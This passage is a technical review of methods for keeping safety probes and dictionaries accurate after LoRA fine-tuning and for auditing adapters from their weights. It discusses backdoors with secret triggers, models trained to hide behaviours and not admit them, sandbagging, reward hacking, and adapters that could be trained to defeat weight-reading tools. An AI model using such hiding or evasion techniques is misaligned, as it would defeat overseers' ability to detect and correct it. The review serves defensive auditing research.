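Du and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. Without the penalty, the refusal direction kept rotating throughout training, most sharply during the first pass through the data. Shire and Kim's adapters also did the most damage to thresholds early in training.

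The penalty reduced the turning, but a strong penalty throughout training made the model worse at its new task. Du and colleagues therefore applied it only at the start, for about four passes through the data with the Llama models and sixteen with Qwen2, and then trained normally. These are their results for Llama-2-7B, with attacks averaged over six sets of harmful prompts:

| Training method | Attacks that succeeded | Task accuracy |
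|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary adapter | 61% | 66.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 43% | 57.2% |
| Freezing the layers most important for safety | 47% | 59.6% |
| Adding a safety vector to the weights afterwards | 49% | 64.2% |
| Adding 1,000 safety examples to the data | 35% | 66.8% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% | 66.2% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20% | 66.4% |
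| Strong penalty at the start, plus safety examples | 13% | 67.0% |

Safe LoRA lost more than a third of the accuracy gain from ordinary training, which fits the view that it mostly shrinks the adapter. The early penalty did not visibly reduce task performance. On Llama-3-8B, the light penalty was much less effective, lowering the attack success rate only from 71% to 63%, but the strong early penalty with safety examples lowered it to 9%.

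It is less clear whether an old probe would have kept working. Du and colleagues measured drift by recomputing the refusal direction on the updated model and comparing it with the original. This measure would miss an update that adds the same vector to every activation, because the two averages whose difference defines the direction would move together. Such a shift can still ruin an alarm threshold, as it did in many of the released updates. The penalty opposes such shifts, but only on the training responses, while a probe for harmful requests is applied to prompts, including harmful ones that may look nothing like the training data.

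### Penalising drift in every direction

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, try to keep the overall geometry of the activations fixed. They start with a bound on how much an update can change a model's average loss. When the output layer is frozen, as it usually is with LoRA, the bound is

|change in loss| ≤ K × √((ρ₀ − ρ₁)² + 2ρ₀ρ₁(1 − Ω))

Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the root-mean-square lengths of the old and new activations just before the output layer. K is the largest distance between the output vectors of any two tokens. Ω measures how similar the two sets of activations are. It is the sum of the dot products between each token's old and new activations, divided by the overall sizes of the two sets. It equals 1 only if the new activations are a scaled copy of the old ones.

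The quantity under the square root is the mean squared length of the activation drift. It uses the model's original axes, so a rotation counts as drift. Many standard similarity measures ignore rotation, so they are a poor guide to whether a frozen tool still works.

As a guarantee about the loss, the bound is too loose to use. For one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B it allowed a change of 98, while the actual change was 0.036. Lin and Sun use it to rank updates, which it does well, and to build a training penalty:

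loss = task loss + λ(1 − Ω)

They calculate Ω on 32 fixed reference texts. In their main test, they trained rank-32 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and measured how much the loss changed on five other benchmarks. The geometry penalty reduced the average change from 0.843 to 0.681. Replay, which trains on the reference texts as well as TruthfulQA, reduced it only to 0.764. In a separate comparison, the average change was 0.680 with the geometry penalty, and 0.751 and 0.763 with two methods that penalise movement of the weights. The geometry penalty also had the lowest loss on TruthfulQA.

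The benefit depended on the task. When Lin and Sun trained Llama on questions about social bias, or Qwen3-8B on either task, the penalty raised or lowered average forgetting by less than 10%.

Even in the successful case, the activations moved a long way. The penalty raised average Ω from 0.906 to 0.931. If the activations keep the same length, the drift is √(2(1 − Ω)) times that length, so it fell from about 43% to 37%. Drift of that size along w can easily break a probe. The penalty also acts only on the final activations, while most probes and dictionaries are applied to earlier layers.

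Morelli and colleagues freeze a dictionary trained on the original model and penalise any part of the activation change that lies outside the span of its directions. They also limit how much the feature values change, in the simplest version by penalising the sum of the absolute changes. They want fine-tuning to change the strength of relevant existing features without adding irrelevant new ones.

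The limit on feature changes matters because a dictionary usually has more directions than the activations have dimensions, so requiring changes to stay within the span of those directions may rule out very little.

The old dictionary's good reconstruction after this training shows that a constraint can preserve at least reconstruction quality. But the loss function used that same dictionary, so some of its good performance is a direct result of the training objective. A second dictionary, trained separately on the original model and not used in the fine-tuning, would be a fairer test.

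### Fixing the directions an adapter can write in

A rank limit controls how many directions an adapter can write in but lets training choose them. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, fix the directions too. They replace the matrix B with a product UC:

Δh = UCAh

The columns of U are fixed, orthogonal directions, and training changes only C and A. If an auditor could approve U before training, the adapter could not write outside the approved directions.

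Sato and colleagues adapted three matrices in each of four layers, using 1,024 training examples per task. On the GSM8K word problems, accuracy depended heavily on how they chose U:

| Choice of directions | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32% | 48% |
| Ordinary adapter, no fixed directions | 61% | 62% |
| Random | 32% | 50% |
| Main directions of the base model's activations | 27% | 50% |
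| Directions taken from a partly trained adapter | 57% | 64% |

Both ways of fixing the directions in advance blocked nearly all the learning. Directions from a partly trained adapter worked well, but an auditor can't know these until training is under way. In a separate test on Qwen, final accuracy was 31% when the directions were fixed after 100 steps and 53% when they were fixed after 300. On another mathematics benchmark, however, Llama reached 46.5% accuracy with the main activation directions fixed in advance, close to the ordinary adapter's 47.1%.

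The fixed sets of allowed directions were tiny, so these results are less discouraging for auditors than they seem. When Sato and colleagues projected a trained Qwen adapter onto the random directions, only 0.6% of its squared size remained, which implies that the set covered less than 1% of the space. An auditor who wants to protect a few probes would instead rule out a few directions and allow all the others.

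Sato and colleagues tested something close to this by removing only the part of each trained adapter that lay within the random directions. Accuracy stayed at 62% for Qwen and 63% for Llama, so an adapter can lose a few arbitrary directions without a visible drop in accuracy. Removing the direction a probe uses may do more harm, because that direction is not arbitrary and the new task may depend on it.

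Even an ideal choice of U controls only what an adapter writes directly. One of the three adapted matrices computes attention queries, so its effect on the residual stream can fall outside U.

### KL penalties that depend on predicted harm

A KL penalty keeps an updated model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model. A weak penalty may fail to prevent harm, while a strong one can stop the model from learning its task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength according to how harmful each batch of training data appears to be:

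loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × KL divergence

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

The risk score s runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In one version, a linear probe computes it from the reference model's activations on the prompt. In the other, a separate language model scores the replies.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. After ordinary training, about 97% of attacks succeeded. With the adaptive penalty, 2% to 9% succeeded, close to the original models' rates. With a constraint of fixed strength, 4% to 14% succeeded. Adapting the strength therefore added little in this test, which is unsurprising because all the training examples were harmful and called for a strong penalty.

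The adaptive penalty helped more against a backdoor. Half the examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other half taught it to comply when a trigger phrase was present. In four of the five models, attacks with the trigger succeeded 90 to 95% of the time after ordinary training, 21 to 46% with the fixed constraint and 4 to 18% with the adaptive penalty. Goel and colleagues report that the models still performed competitively on general instructions and GSM8K.

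The probe in this method does not go out of date because it always reads the frozen reference model. An operator with an unmerged adapter could do the same after deployment by running each prompt through the model with the adapter switched off and applying the old probe there. This would require a second pass over the prompt but leave the probe's ranking and alarm threshold unchanged. The probe would still detect harmful requests, but it would not show how the adapter changes the model's response to them.

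A KL penalty doesn't give a probe on the updated model the same protection. Nielsen and colleagues showed that similar outputs don't guarantee similar representations, and a later experiment on training against probes gives a practical example.

### Training against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes to change a model's behaviour rather than just to monitor it. The model writes replies, a probe scores their activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and training pushes those scores down:

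loss = probe penalty + β × KL divergence

The KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. The researchers trained rank-64 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices in every layer. For harmfulness, they used a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused requests and a Mistral 7B model that lacked safety training. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

When the probe stayed frozen throughout training, its scores improved but the replies remained harmful. Harmful and benign replies were still separable along the probe's direction, but both had moved towards the benign side of the old threshold. The probe's ranking therefore largely survived, but the old threshold was no longer reliable. Shire and Kim's study had a similar result, although here the model was trained directly against the probe.

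Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmful replies became less common, and Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original models' general performance. However, the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused openly. They often reinterpreted a request as something harmless or produced broken text.

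Over the course of training, the updated probe's weight vector turned by up to about 90 degrees, despite the KL term. Some of this may come from the repeated refitting, which also moves dictionary features when the model stays the same. The information itself remained easy to read. The researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and compared their best AUROC at any layer with that of probes fitted to the original models:

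| Model and property | Original model | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against several nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The result also held reasonably well on other datasets, where AUROC fell by at most 0.06. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of this work, states that new probes could separate harmful from benign activations at every layer. In the later paper, however, some late layers became harder to read when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch after each step.

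These findings support refitting a probe rather than keeping the old one. A refitted probe can confirm that the model still represents harmfulness, but building one requires new labelled examples. Once a probe has served as a training target, its readings are no longer independent evidence about the model, so an auditor needs other probes that were not used in the training.

### Protecting one direction or all of them

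Protecting known directions does not protect the others, and an auditor may later need to look for something along one of those. Suppose an update moves an activation by a fixed distance in 4096 dimensions, and the developer forbids movement along 100 of them. If the movement is otherwise random, its typical component along each remaining dimension grows by a factor of √(4096/3996), or about 1.2%. The constraint therefore helps the 100 protected probes but makes probes for other topics very slightly less reliable than they would be without it.

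The topics that need protection are also hard to guess. In Duan's experiments, safety training damaged the privacy probe far more than the refusal-compliance probe. A developer who protected only the refusal direction might have left the probe most at risk unprotected.

Protecting every direction completely would prevent the model from learning, because its activations could never change. Lin and Sun's geometry penalty is a compromise that discourages drift in all directions without forbidding it. So far it has reduced drift only modestly.

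### The missing experiment

Most of these studies measured refusals or task performance. The two that reported on an old tool used one that had also helped to train the model:

| Method | What training restricts | Main results measured | Old tools tested on the updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | The adapter's output directions | Harmful replies, task scores | None reported |
| Refusal-direction penalty | Movement along one direction per layer | Harmful replies, task accuracy | None reported |
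| Geometry penalty | Average drift of the final activations | Loss on old and new tasks | None reported |
| Dictionary-based penalty | Drift outside a dictionary's directions, and changes in its features | Reconstruction, features kept | The dictionary used in training |
| Fixed write directions | The adapter's output directions | Task accuracy | None reported |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Output probabilities | Harmful replies, task scores | None reported |
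| Training against probes | Probe scores and output probabilities | Harmful replies, honesty, general performance | The probe used in training |

A direct test would fit probes for many topics, along with a dictionary, to one model. Researchers would give some of the probes to the constrained training methods and hold out the rest. They would then train copies of the model on the same data with full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and each constraint, and compare copies that learned the new task equally well. One copy should be trained with a penalty along random directions, to show whether the choice of direction matters or any penalty would help.

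Researchers would next run all the old tools on every copy of the model without refitting them. They would record each probe's AUROC, its false-positive and true-positive rates at the old threshold, and the dictionary's reconstruction error and active features. The training data should also teach the model a new behaviour, such as responding to a secret trigger. Otherwise, a constraint could pass every test by keeping the old readings stable, even if the tools failed to detect what the update had added.

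## Reading the adapter's own weights

The methods so far are meant to keep old tools accurate on a changed model. An auditor could instead examine the change itself. An adapter is a small file that holds the entire update, including anything the old probes and dictionaries would miss. But the file contains only numbers, and researchers have had mixed success turning them into a description of what the adapter does.

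### Read and write directions

The entries of A and B are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

The model uses only the product BA, so replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, doesn't change its behavior. Two files can therefore store completely different values for B and A and still contain the same adapter.

The singular value decomposition removes nearly all of this ambiguity because it depends only on the product. In each of its r components, v is the adapter's read direction, u is its write direction, and σ is its strength.

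At rank 1, G is just a nonzero number. Suppose that α/r is 1 and training produces

b = (0, 6, 8) and a = (0.03, 0.04, 0)

Dividing b by 10 and multiplying a by 10 gives a different file for the same adapter. To get the standard form from either file, scale both vectors to length 1 and multiply their original lengths together:

u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), σ = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

For the input x = (10, 5, 2), v·x is 10, so the output shifts by 0.5 × 10 × u = (0, 3, 4). For the input (8, −6, 1), v·x is zero, so the output doesn't change.

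The directions u and v are still slightly ambiguous. Reversing both gives the same product, so researchers need a rule for choosing the sign. If two pieces have equal strength, their directions can also rotate together without changing the delta.

At higher ranks, the standard form may not match what the adapter has learned. Suppose an adapter has learned two rules of equal strength. One reads p₁ and writes q₁, and the other reads p₂ and writes q₂, where all four vectors have length 1. The write directions are at right angles, but the read directions have a cosine of 0.5 because the two rules apply to similar texts. The decomposition then returns the write directions

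(q₁ + q₂)/√2 and (q₁ − q₂)/√2

with strengths of 1.22 and 0.71. Each mixes the two rules equally. The same mixing occurs for any overlap between the read directions, however small, because the decomposition allows only directions at right angles to one another. An auditor who tried to name these directions one at a time would be trying to name mixtures.

### What a rank-1 adapter responds to

A rank-1 adapter avoids this problem within each matrix, since it has only one piece there. Ward and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek's R1 model. It had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the original model, but recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning:

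| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500, mathematics problems | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME result is imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The adapter gained 8 problems and full fine-tuning gained 11.

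The adapter produces 448 numbers per token, one for each of the three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers. To interpret each number, Ward and colleagues gathered the 64 training passages where it was largest and gave them to the language model GPT-5-mini. The model described the passages in at most ten words, then graded whether they all fitted one clear meaning.

Only 22% of the adapter's directions got the top grade, about the same share as for neurons in the original model's MLP layers. One direction responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

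Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% got the top grade and another 22% had a broad but consistent meaning. Many concerned mathematical symbols or the steps of an argument. This suggests that much of the adapter's activity is interpretable but spread over combinations of matrices.

The grades are weak evidence that the descriptions are right, because the same language model wrote and graded them and saw only the passages with the strongest responses. Ward and colleagues suspect that this method often misses a feature's true role. A better test would use the descriptions to predict responses to new text. The descriptions also cover only when a direction responds, not how it affects the model's output. Ward and colleagues tried steering the model along the adapter's directions, but they needed more than 50 times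 the normal strength to see a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly.

Getting these numbers also requires running text through the model. If an adapter responds to a secret phrase that none of the text contains, the numbers may look ordinary. This is one reason to try reading the weights directly.

### Classifying adapters from their weights

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label an adapter without running it. Their method first puts each adapted matrix into standard form by splitting B and A into orthogonal directions and two small r by r matrices, then decomposing the product of the small matrices. This avoids multiplying out BA, and in their test it took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for decomposing the full matrix. A transformer then combines the pieces within each matrix, combines the results across matrices, and predicts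 a label.

Han and colleagues trained it on collections of adapters whose training data they knew. Some adapters were for the image generator Stable Diffusion and had learned from photographs of faces or birds with particular attributes. Others were for Llama-3.2-3B and had learned from texts that express particular emotions. This table shows how well each method recognised the attributes of adapters it had not seen, measured by AUROC:

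| Adapters trained on | W2T | GLNet, which also handles the ambiguity | Simple network on raw A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.516 |
| Birds | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.478 |
| Emotional texts | 0.613 | 0.478 | 0.494 |

The simple network did no better than guessing. When Han and colleagues fed W2T the raw matrices instead of the standard form, its performance fell almost to chance, so the ambiguity is a serious practical obstacle. But even W2T did only slightly better than chance on the emotion task, which is the closest to an auditor's problem.

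W2T predicted performance much better than the simple network. For Llama adapters trained on school science questions with different settings, its estimates of test accuracy were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.29 for the network. Without further training, W2T could also find adapters for the same task in a mixed collection, scoring 66 out of 100 on a ranking measure. Comparing the raw weights directly scored 36, though it did better than W2T on school word problems, one of the four tasks.

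W2T can only choose among labels from its training data, and an auditor usually doesn't know which label to look for. Han and colleagues did not test W2T on hidden or harmful behaviour, and it does not handle merged adapters.

### Training a model to describe its own update

A reader that outputs text could reveal a behaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The method trains a second adapter, the interpreter, to make a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it.

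The researchers created thousands of adapters with known effects and trained a single interpreter to work with all of them. During training, they attached the interpreter and one of the adapters to the base model, asked a question such as what topic the model had been trained on, and adjusted only the interpreter to make the correct answer more likely. At test time, the auditor attaches the interpreter to an unfamiliar fine-tuned model and asks the same question, so this method, unlike W2T, runs the adapter.

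In the first experiment, each adapter made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the interpreter on 4,660 rank-1 adapters and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the interpreter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions. The interpreter did about as well as guessing from 20 replies to questions that included the secret code.

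It scored nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character that was not in its training data. It also worked on higher-rank adapters. On fully fine-tuned models, it still did well for Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B.

In the second experiment, each adapter learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and a new interpreter had to recover the headline. After training on 8,760 such adapters, the interpreter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

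Each interpreter was almost useless on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic interpreter scored 1.25 at recovering headlines, and the headline interpreter scored 1.22 at naming topics. High scores on familiar kinds of adapter are therefore weak evidence that an interpreter can read an adapter that has learned something else.

The method also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained the interpreter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. Triggers may be harder to find than behaviours. Someone reading a program that checks a password can see what it does after the right password is entered, without being able to work out the password easily. Goel and colleagues consider this explanation partly speculative.

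Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the approach to Llama-3.3-70B and much more varied training behaviours. They also added a second stage of training that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. Using a larger model helped most. The interpreter can be tiny. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already accessible inside the fine-tuned model and takes only light prompting to elicit.

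### AuditBench

Shenoy and colleagues tested their method on *AuditBench* (2026), 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or promoting one country's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. All 56 are LoRA fine-tunes, according to the LessWrong post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*.

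In the standard test, an investigator, which is another language model, chats with the suspect model, uses one of the auditing tools, and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that examines the model's internals.

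Counting a success when any of ten guesses is correct hides false reports, and introspection adapters make many. They often attribute behaviours from their own training set to models that lack them. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33% of its answers mentioned this behaviour. But 16% of its answers about AuditBench models also mentioned it, though none of those models had it.

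The reports can also miss the most important part of what a model learned. One test model had learned 52 ways to exploit the scoring system used in its training. The introspection adapter reported 16 of them but never the underlying goal of getting high scores. In another test, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. The method identified the missing refusals at least once for seven of the nine, but never mentioned the code.

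Some AuditBench models do not reliably behave as described. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. A reader that fails on one of the other six may therefore have missed very little, and a success may only reflect traces of training that hardly affect what the model does.

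### Answering questions about the weights

Like W2T, the method in *LoRAcles* (2026) takes the adapter's weights as input instead of running the adapter, but it outputs text. A LoRAcle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's adapter.

Training the LoRAcle requires no hand-designed behaviours. The researchers train an adapter on a few ordinary documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. In one example from the *LoRAcles* training data, the adapter learned from advice on managing asthma, and the correct answer summarises that advice. The researchers used up to 100,000 such adapters, and performance kept improving as they added more.

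According to the abstract, LoRAcles achieve the best results so far on AuditBench and are the first tool with some success at naming semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a message. That is less discouraging than Goel and colleagues' complete failure to recover three-digit codes, though an arbitrary code may be much harder to recover than a subject. LoRAcles can also describe some behaviours of fully fine-tuned models. However, they often invent behaviours, and they report only the most prominent changes.

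*Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, a model card from the project by ceselder, describes a version for Qwen3-14B trained on 25,000 adapters with ranks from 1 to 32. The reader receives the strongest singular directions from every layer and gives six answers about each AuditBench model. At least one answer was right for 27 of the 56 models, or 48%. But only 13% of all the answers were right, and an auditor would not know which ones.

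Even the 48% is probably too high, because it comes from the training checkpoint that did best on the same benchmark. The score also depends heavily on the wording of the correct answers. Looser descriptions of the hidden behaviours raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, so comparisons between studies are unreliable.

The reader also did better with more directions, up to a point. It got 5 models right with only the strongest direction at each position in the network, 16 with 8 directions, 20 with 32, and 24 with 48. An auditor who examined only the strongest direction in each matrix would therefore probably miss a lot. The score fell to 18 with 64 directions, perhaps because the reader was trained on at most 32. The main test also used 32 directions, but there the reader got 27 models right instead of 20, so the score also depends heavily on other details of the set-up.

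An earlier version scored zero because of the adapter's scaling constant. With the usual factor of α/r, the size of the directions varied 32-fold across ranks, and the reader never learned to use them. Changing the factor to α/√r solved the problem. Removing the ambiguity in A and B is therefore not always enough to make adapters comparable.

According to its model card, *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, a version trained further on about 10,800 adapters with different personas, still did not detect emergent misalignment from financial data. A rank-1 adapter can produce that misalignment, so a reader built to describe adapters can miss a harmful change even when the change is as simple as an adapter allows.

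### How much the weights alone reveal

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared readers that run the adapter with readers that do not. They turned skill documents, which are written instructions for AI agents, into adapters and then tried to recover the instructions. They also gave each reader the wrong adapter, to check that its answers really came from the adapter:

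| Reader | Runs the adapter | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map from weights to text | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Words and similar instructions looked up from the weights | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Small writer trained on top of the adapted model | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |

The first reader ignored the adapter and wrote plausible instructions that happened to match some of the real ones. Without the last column, it would look like a partial success. Other readers need the same check. A LoRAcle for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model passed it, with a loss of 1.93 for the correct weights and 2.47 for mismatched ones (ceselder, *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*). It usually got the general subject right but sometimes got specific names wrong.

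The weights did contain enough information to identify an adapter. A separate network matched all 37 test adapters to the right document among 237 candidates. This could help a platform check that an adapter matches its description, but only if the right document is already among the candidates.

The 38.7% also comes from a favourable case, because the method that produced these adapters had been trained to store the document's text. Swadha and colleagues made other adapters by training on answers that followed the document, without including the document itself, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. With these adapters, the writers that ran the adapter recovered only 1 to 2% of the instructions, less than the 8% they recovered with the wrong adapter. Yet these adapters still provided 47 to 58% of the document's benefit on related tasks, so an adapter can change behaviour in a way that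 a reader almost entirely misses.

For such adapters, the researchers had an AI agent run the base and adapted models side by side and describe the differences. To test whether the agent could find arbitrary behaviour, they trained two adapters for a text game with a hidden rule, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one.

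The benefit of examining the adapter was harder to show when the behaviour was ordinary competence. When an agent examined an adapter trained to play the game well, the instructions it wrote raised the base model's win rate from 25% to 58%. Instructions from an agent with an adapter for an unrelated task still raised it to 52%, because a capable agent can work out most of a good strategy on its own.

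Researchers can compare a direction with the model's output vocabulary to see which words it promotes. Swadha and colleagues did this for the same adapters, using the singular directions of the weight delta. The hidden rule's words ranked first, but they also ranked first for an adapter without the rule. The method worked better on the difference between the two models' activations, which requires running the models. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with that rule, but 447th and 5,113th for the other two. The researchers chose the layer after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

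### Why directions are hard to interpret

An adapter's write direction u can only be interpreted together with the base model, because whether it leads to a refusal or a joke depends on how later layers respond to it. Rotating the whole residual stream would rotate every adapter direction too, without changing the model's behaviour.

Image generators are an easier case than language models, because some of the adapted matrices receive the user's text almost directly. In a language model, the input to a matrix in layer 30 depends on everything the previous 29 layers have done. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this more direct connection to look for images that an adapter's creator has not disclosed. The method searches for prompts that align with the strongest read directions, which does not require generating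 images. It then generates images for only the best candidates, with and without the adapter, and compares them.

Adapters in different layers can also work together. Suppose two layers each have a rank-1 adapter that reads from and writes to the residual stream. The first shifts the stream by σ₁(v₁·x)u₁. If we ignore normalisation and the layers in between, the second responds to that shift by adding

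σ₁σ₂(v₁·x)(v₂·u₁)u₂

Suppose the base model never uses the direction u₁. The first adapter, which writes along u₁, then looks harmless because no original layer responds to its output. If the second adapter's read direction v₂ equals u₁, that adapter looks inactive because ordinary activations have no component in that direction. Together, the two adapters let an input along v₁ trigger whatever behaviour u₂ causes.

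An auditor could look for such pairs by comparing every write direction with every later read direction. Rank-16 adapters on a 32-layer model, with two matrices per layer writing to the stream and five reading from it, give about 1.3 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. This comparison finds only direct connections, not those that pass through the base model's attention and MLP layers.

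Studying parts of an adapter separately can also be misleading. When Ward and colleagues switched off all the MLP adapters and kept the attention adapters, the model did worse than the original on one of the three tests. The attention adapters had presumably learned to work with the MLP adapters, so their effect alone was a poor guide to their contribution when both were active.

Learned readers avoid some of this work by training on many examples, but their reliability then depends on those examples. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to recognise harmless defects from the raw weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 weights, then tested it on backdoors. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.89 for four kinds of backdoor. A hand-made statistic reached 0.93 on the kind it suited best but was no better than guessing on two others. The language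 model worked on more kinds of backdoor, but at the threshold where it caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models.

A determined developer might also train an adapter to defeat a particular tool that reads its weights. AuditBench does not test this, because its models learned to avoid admitting their behaviour in conversation, not to hide it from such a tool.

### What an unmerged adapter offers an auditor

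An unmerged adapter gives the auditor an exact and fairly short list of everything the update can do directly. A rank-16 adapter on seven matrices in each of 32 layers has 3,584 pieces, each with a read direction, a write direction and a strength. A full update to the same matrices can have several hundred thousand pieces. The auditor can also switch off any piece and see what changes.

An auditor who has the original weights can do much of this after full fine-tuning too. *Watch the Weights* uses the strongest singular directions of the weight delta to monitor fine-tuned models without examples of their training data. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its changes over only a few hundred directions, so a shortened list might capture most of the update, but a rare trigger could depend on the directions left out.

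Training every adapter on the same base model and leaving it unmerged also helps learned readers stay accurate. A reader, like a probe, is fitted to one base model, so it can become outdated if a developer merges one adapter and trains the next on top. Merging can also make an older behaviour harder to find. Shenoy and colleagues' method reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them to a clean base model, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the base model from which they trained the interpreter.

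Finally, an operator can record the adapter's responses while the model is in use. At rank 1, this takes only one number per matrix for each token. If a user enters a secret trigger that inspecting the weights had not revealed, some of these numbers may become unusually large. The operator would then have the triggering text and could run it with the adapter on and off to see what the adapter does.
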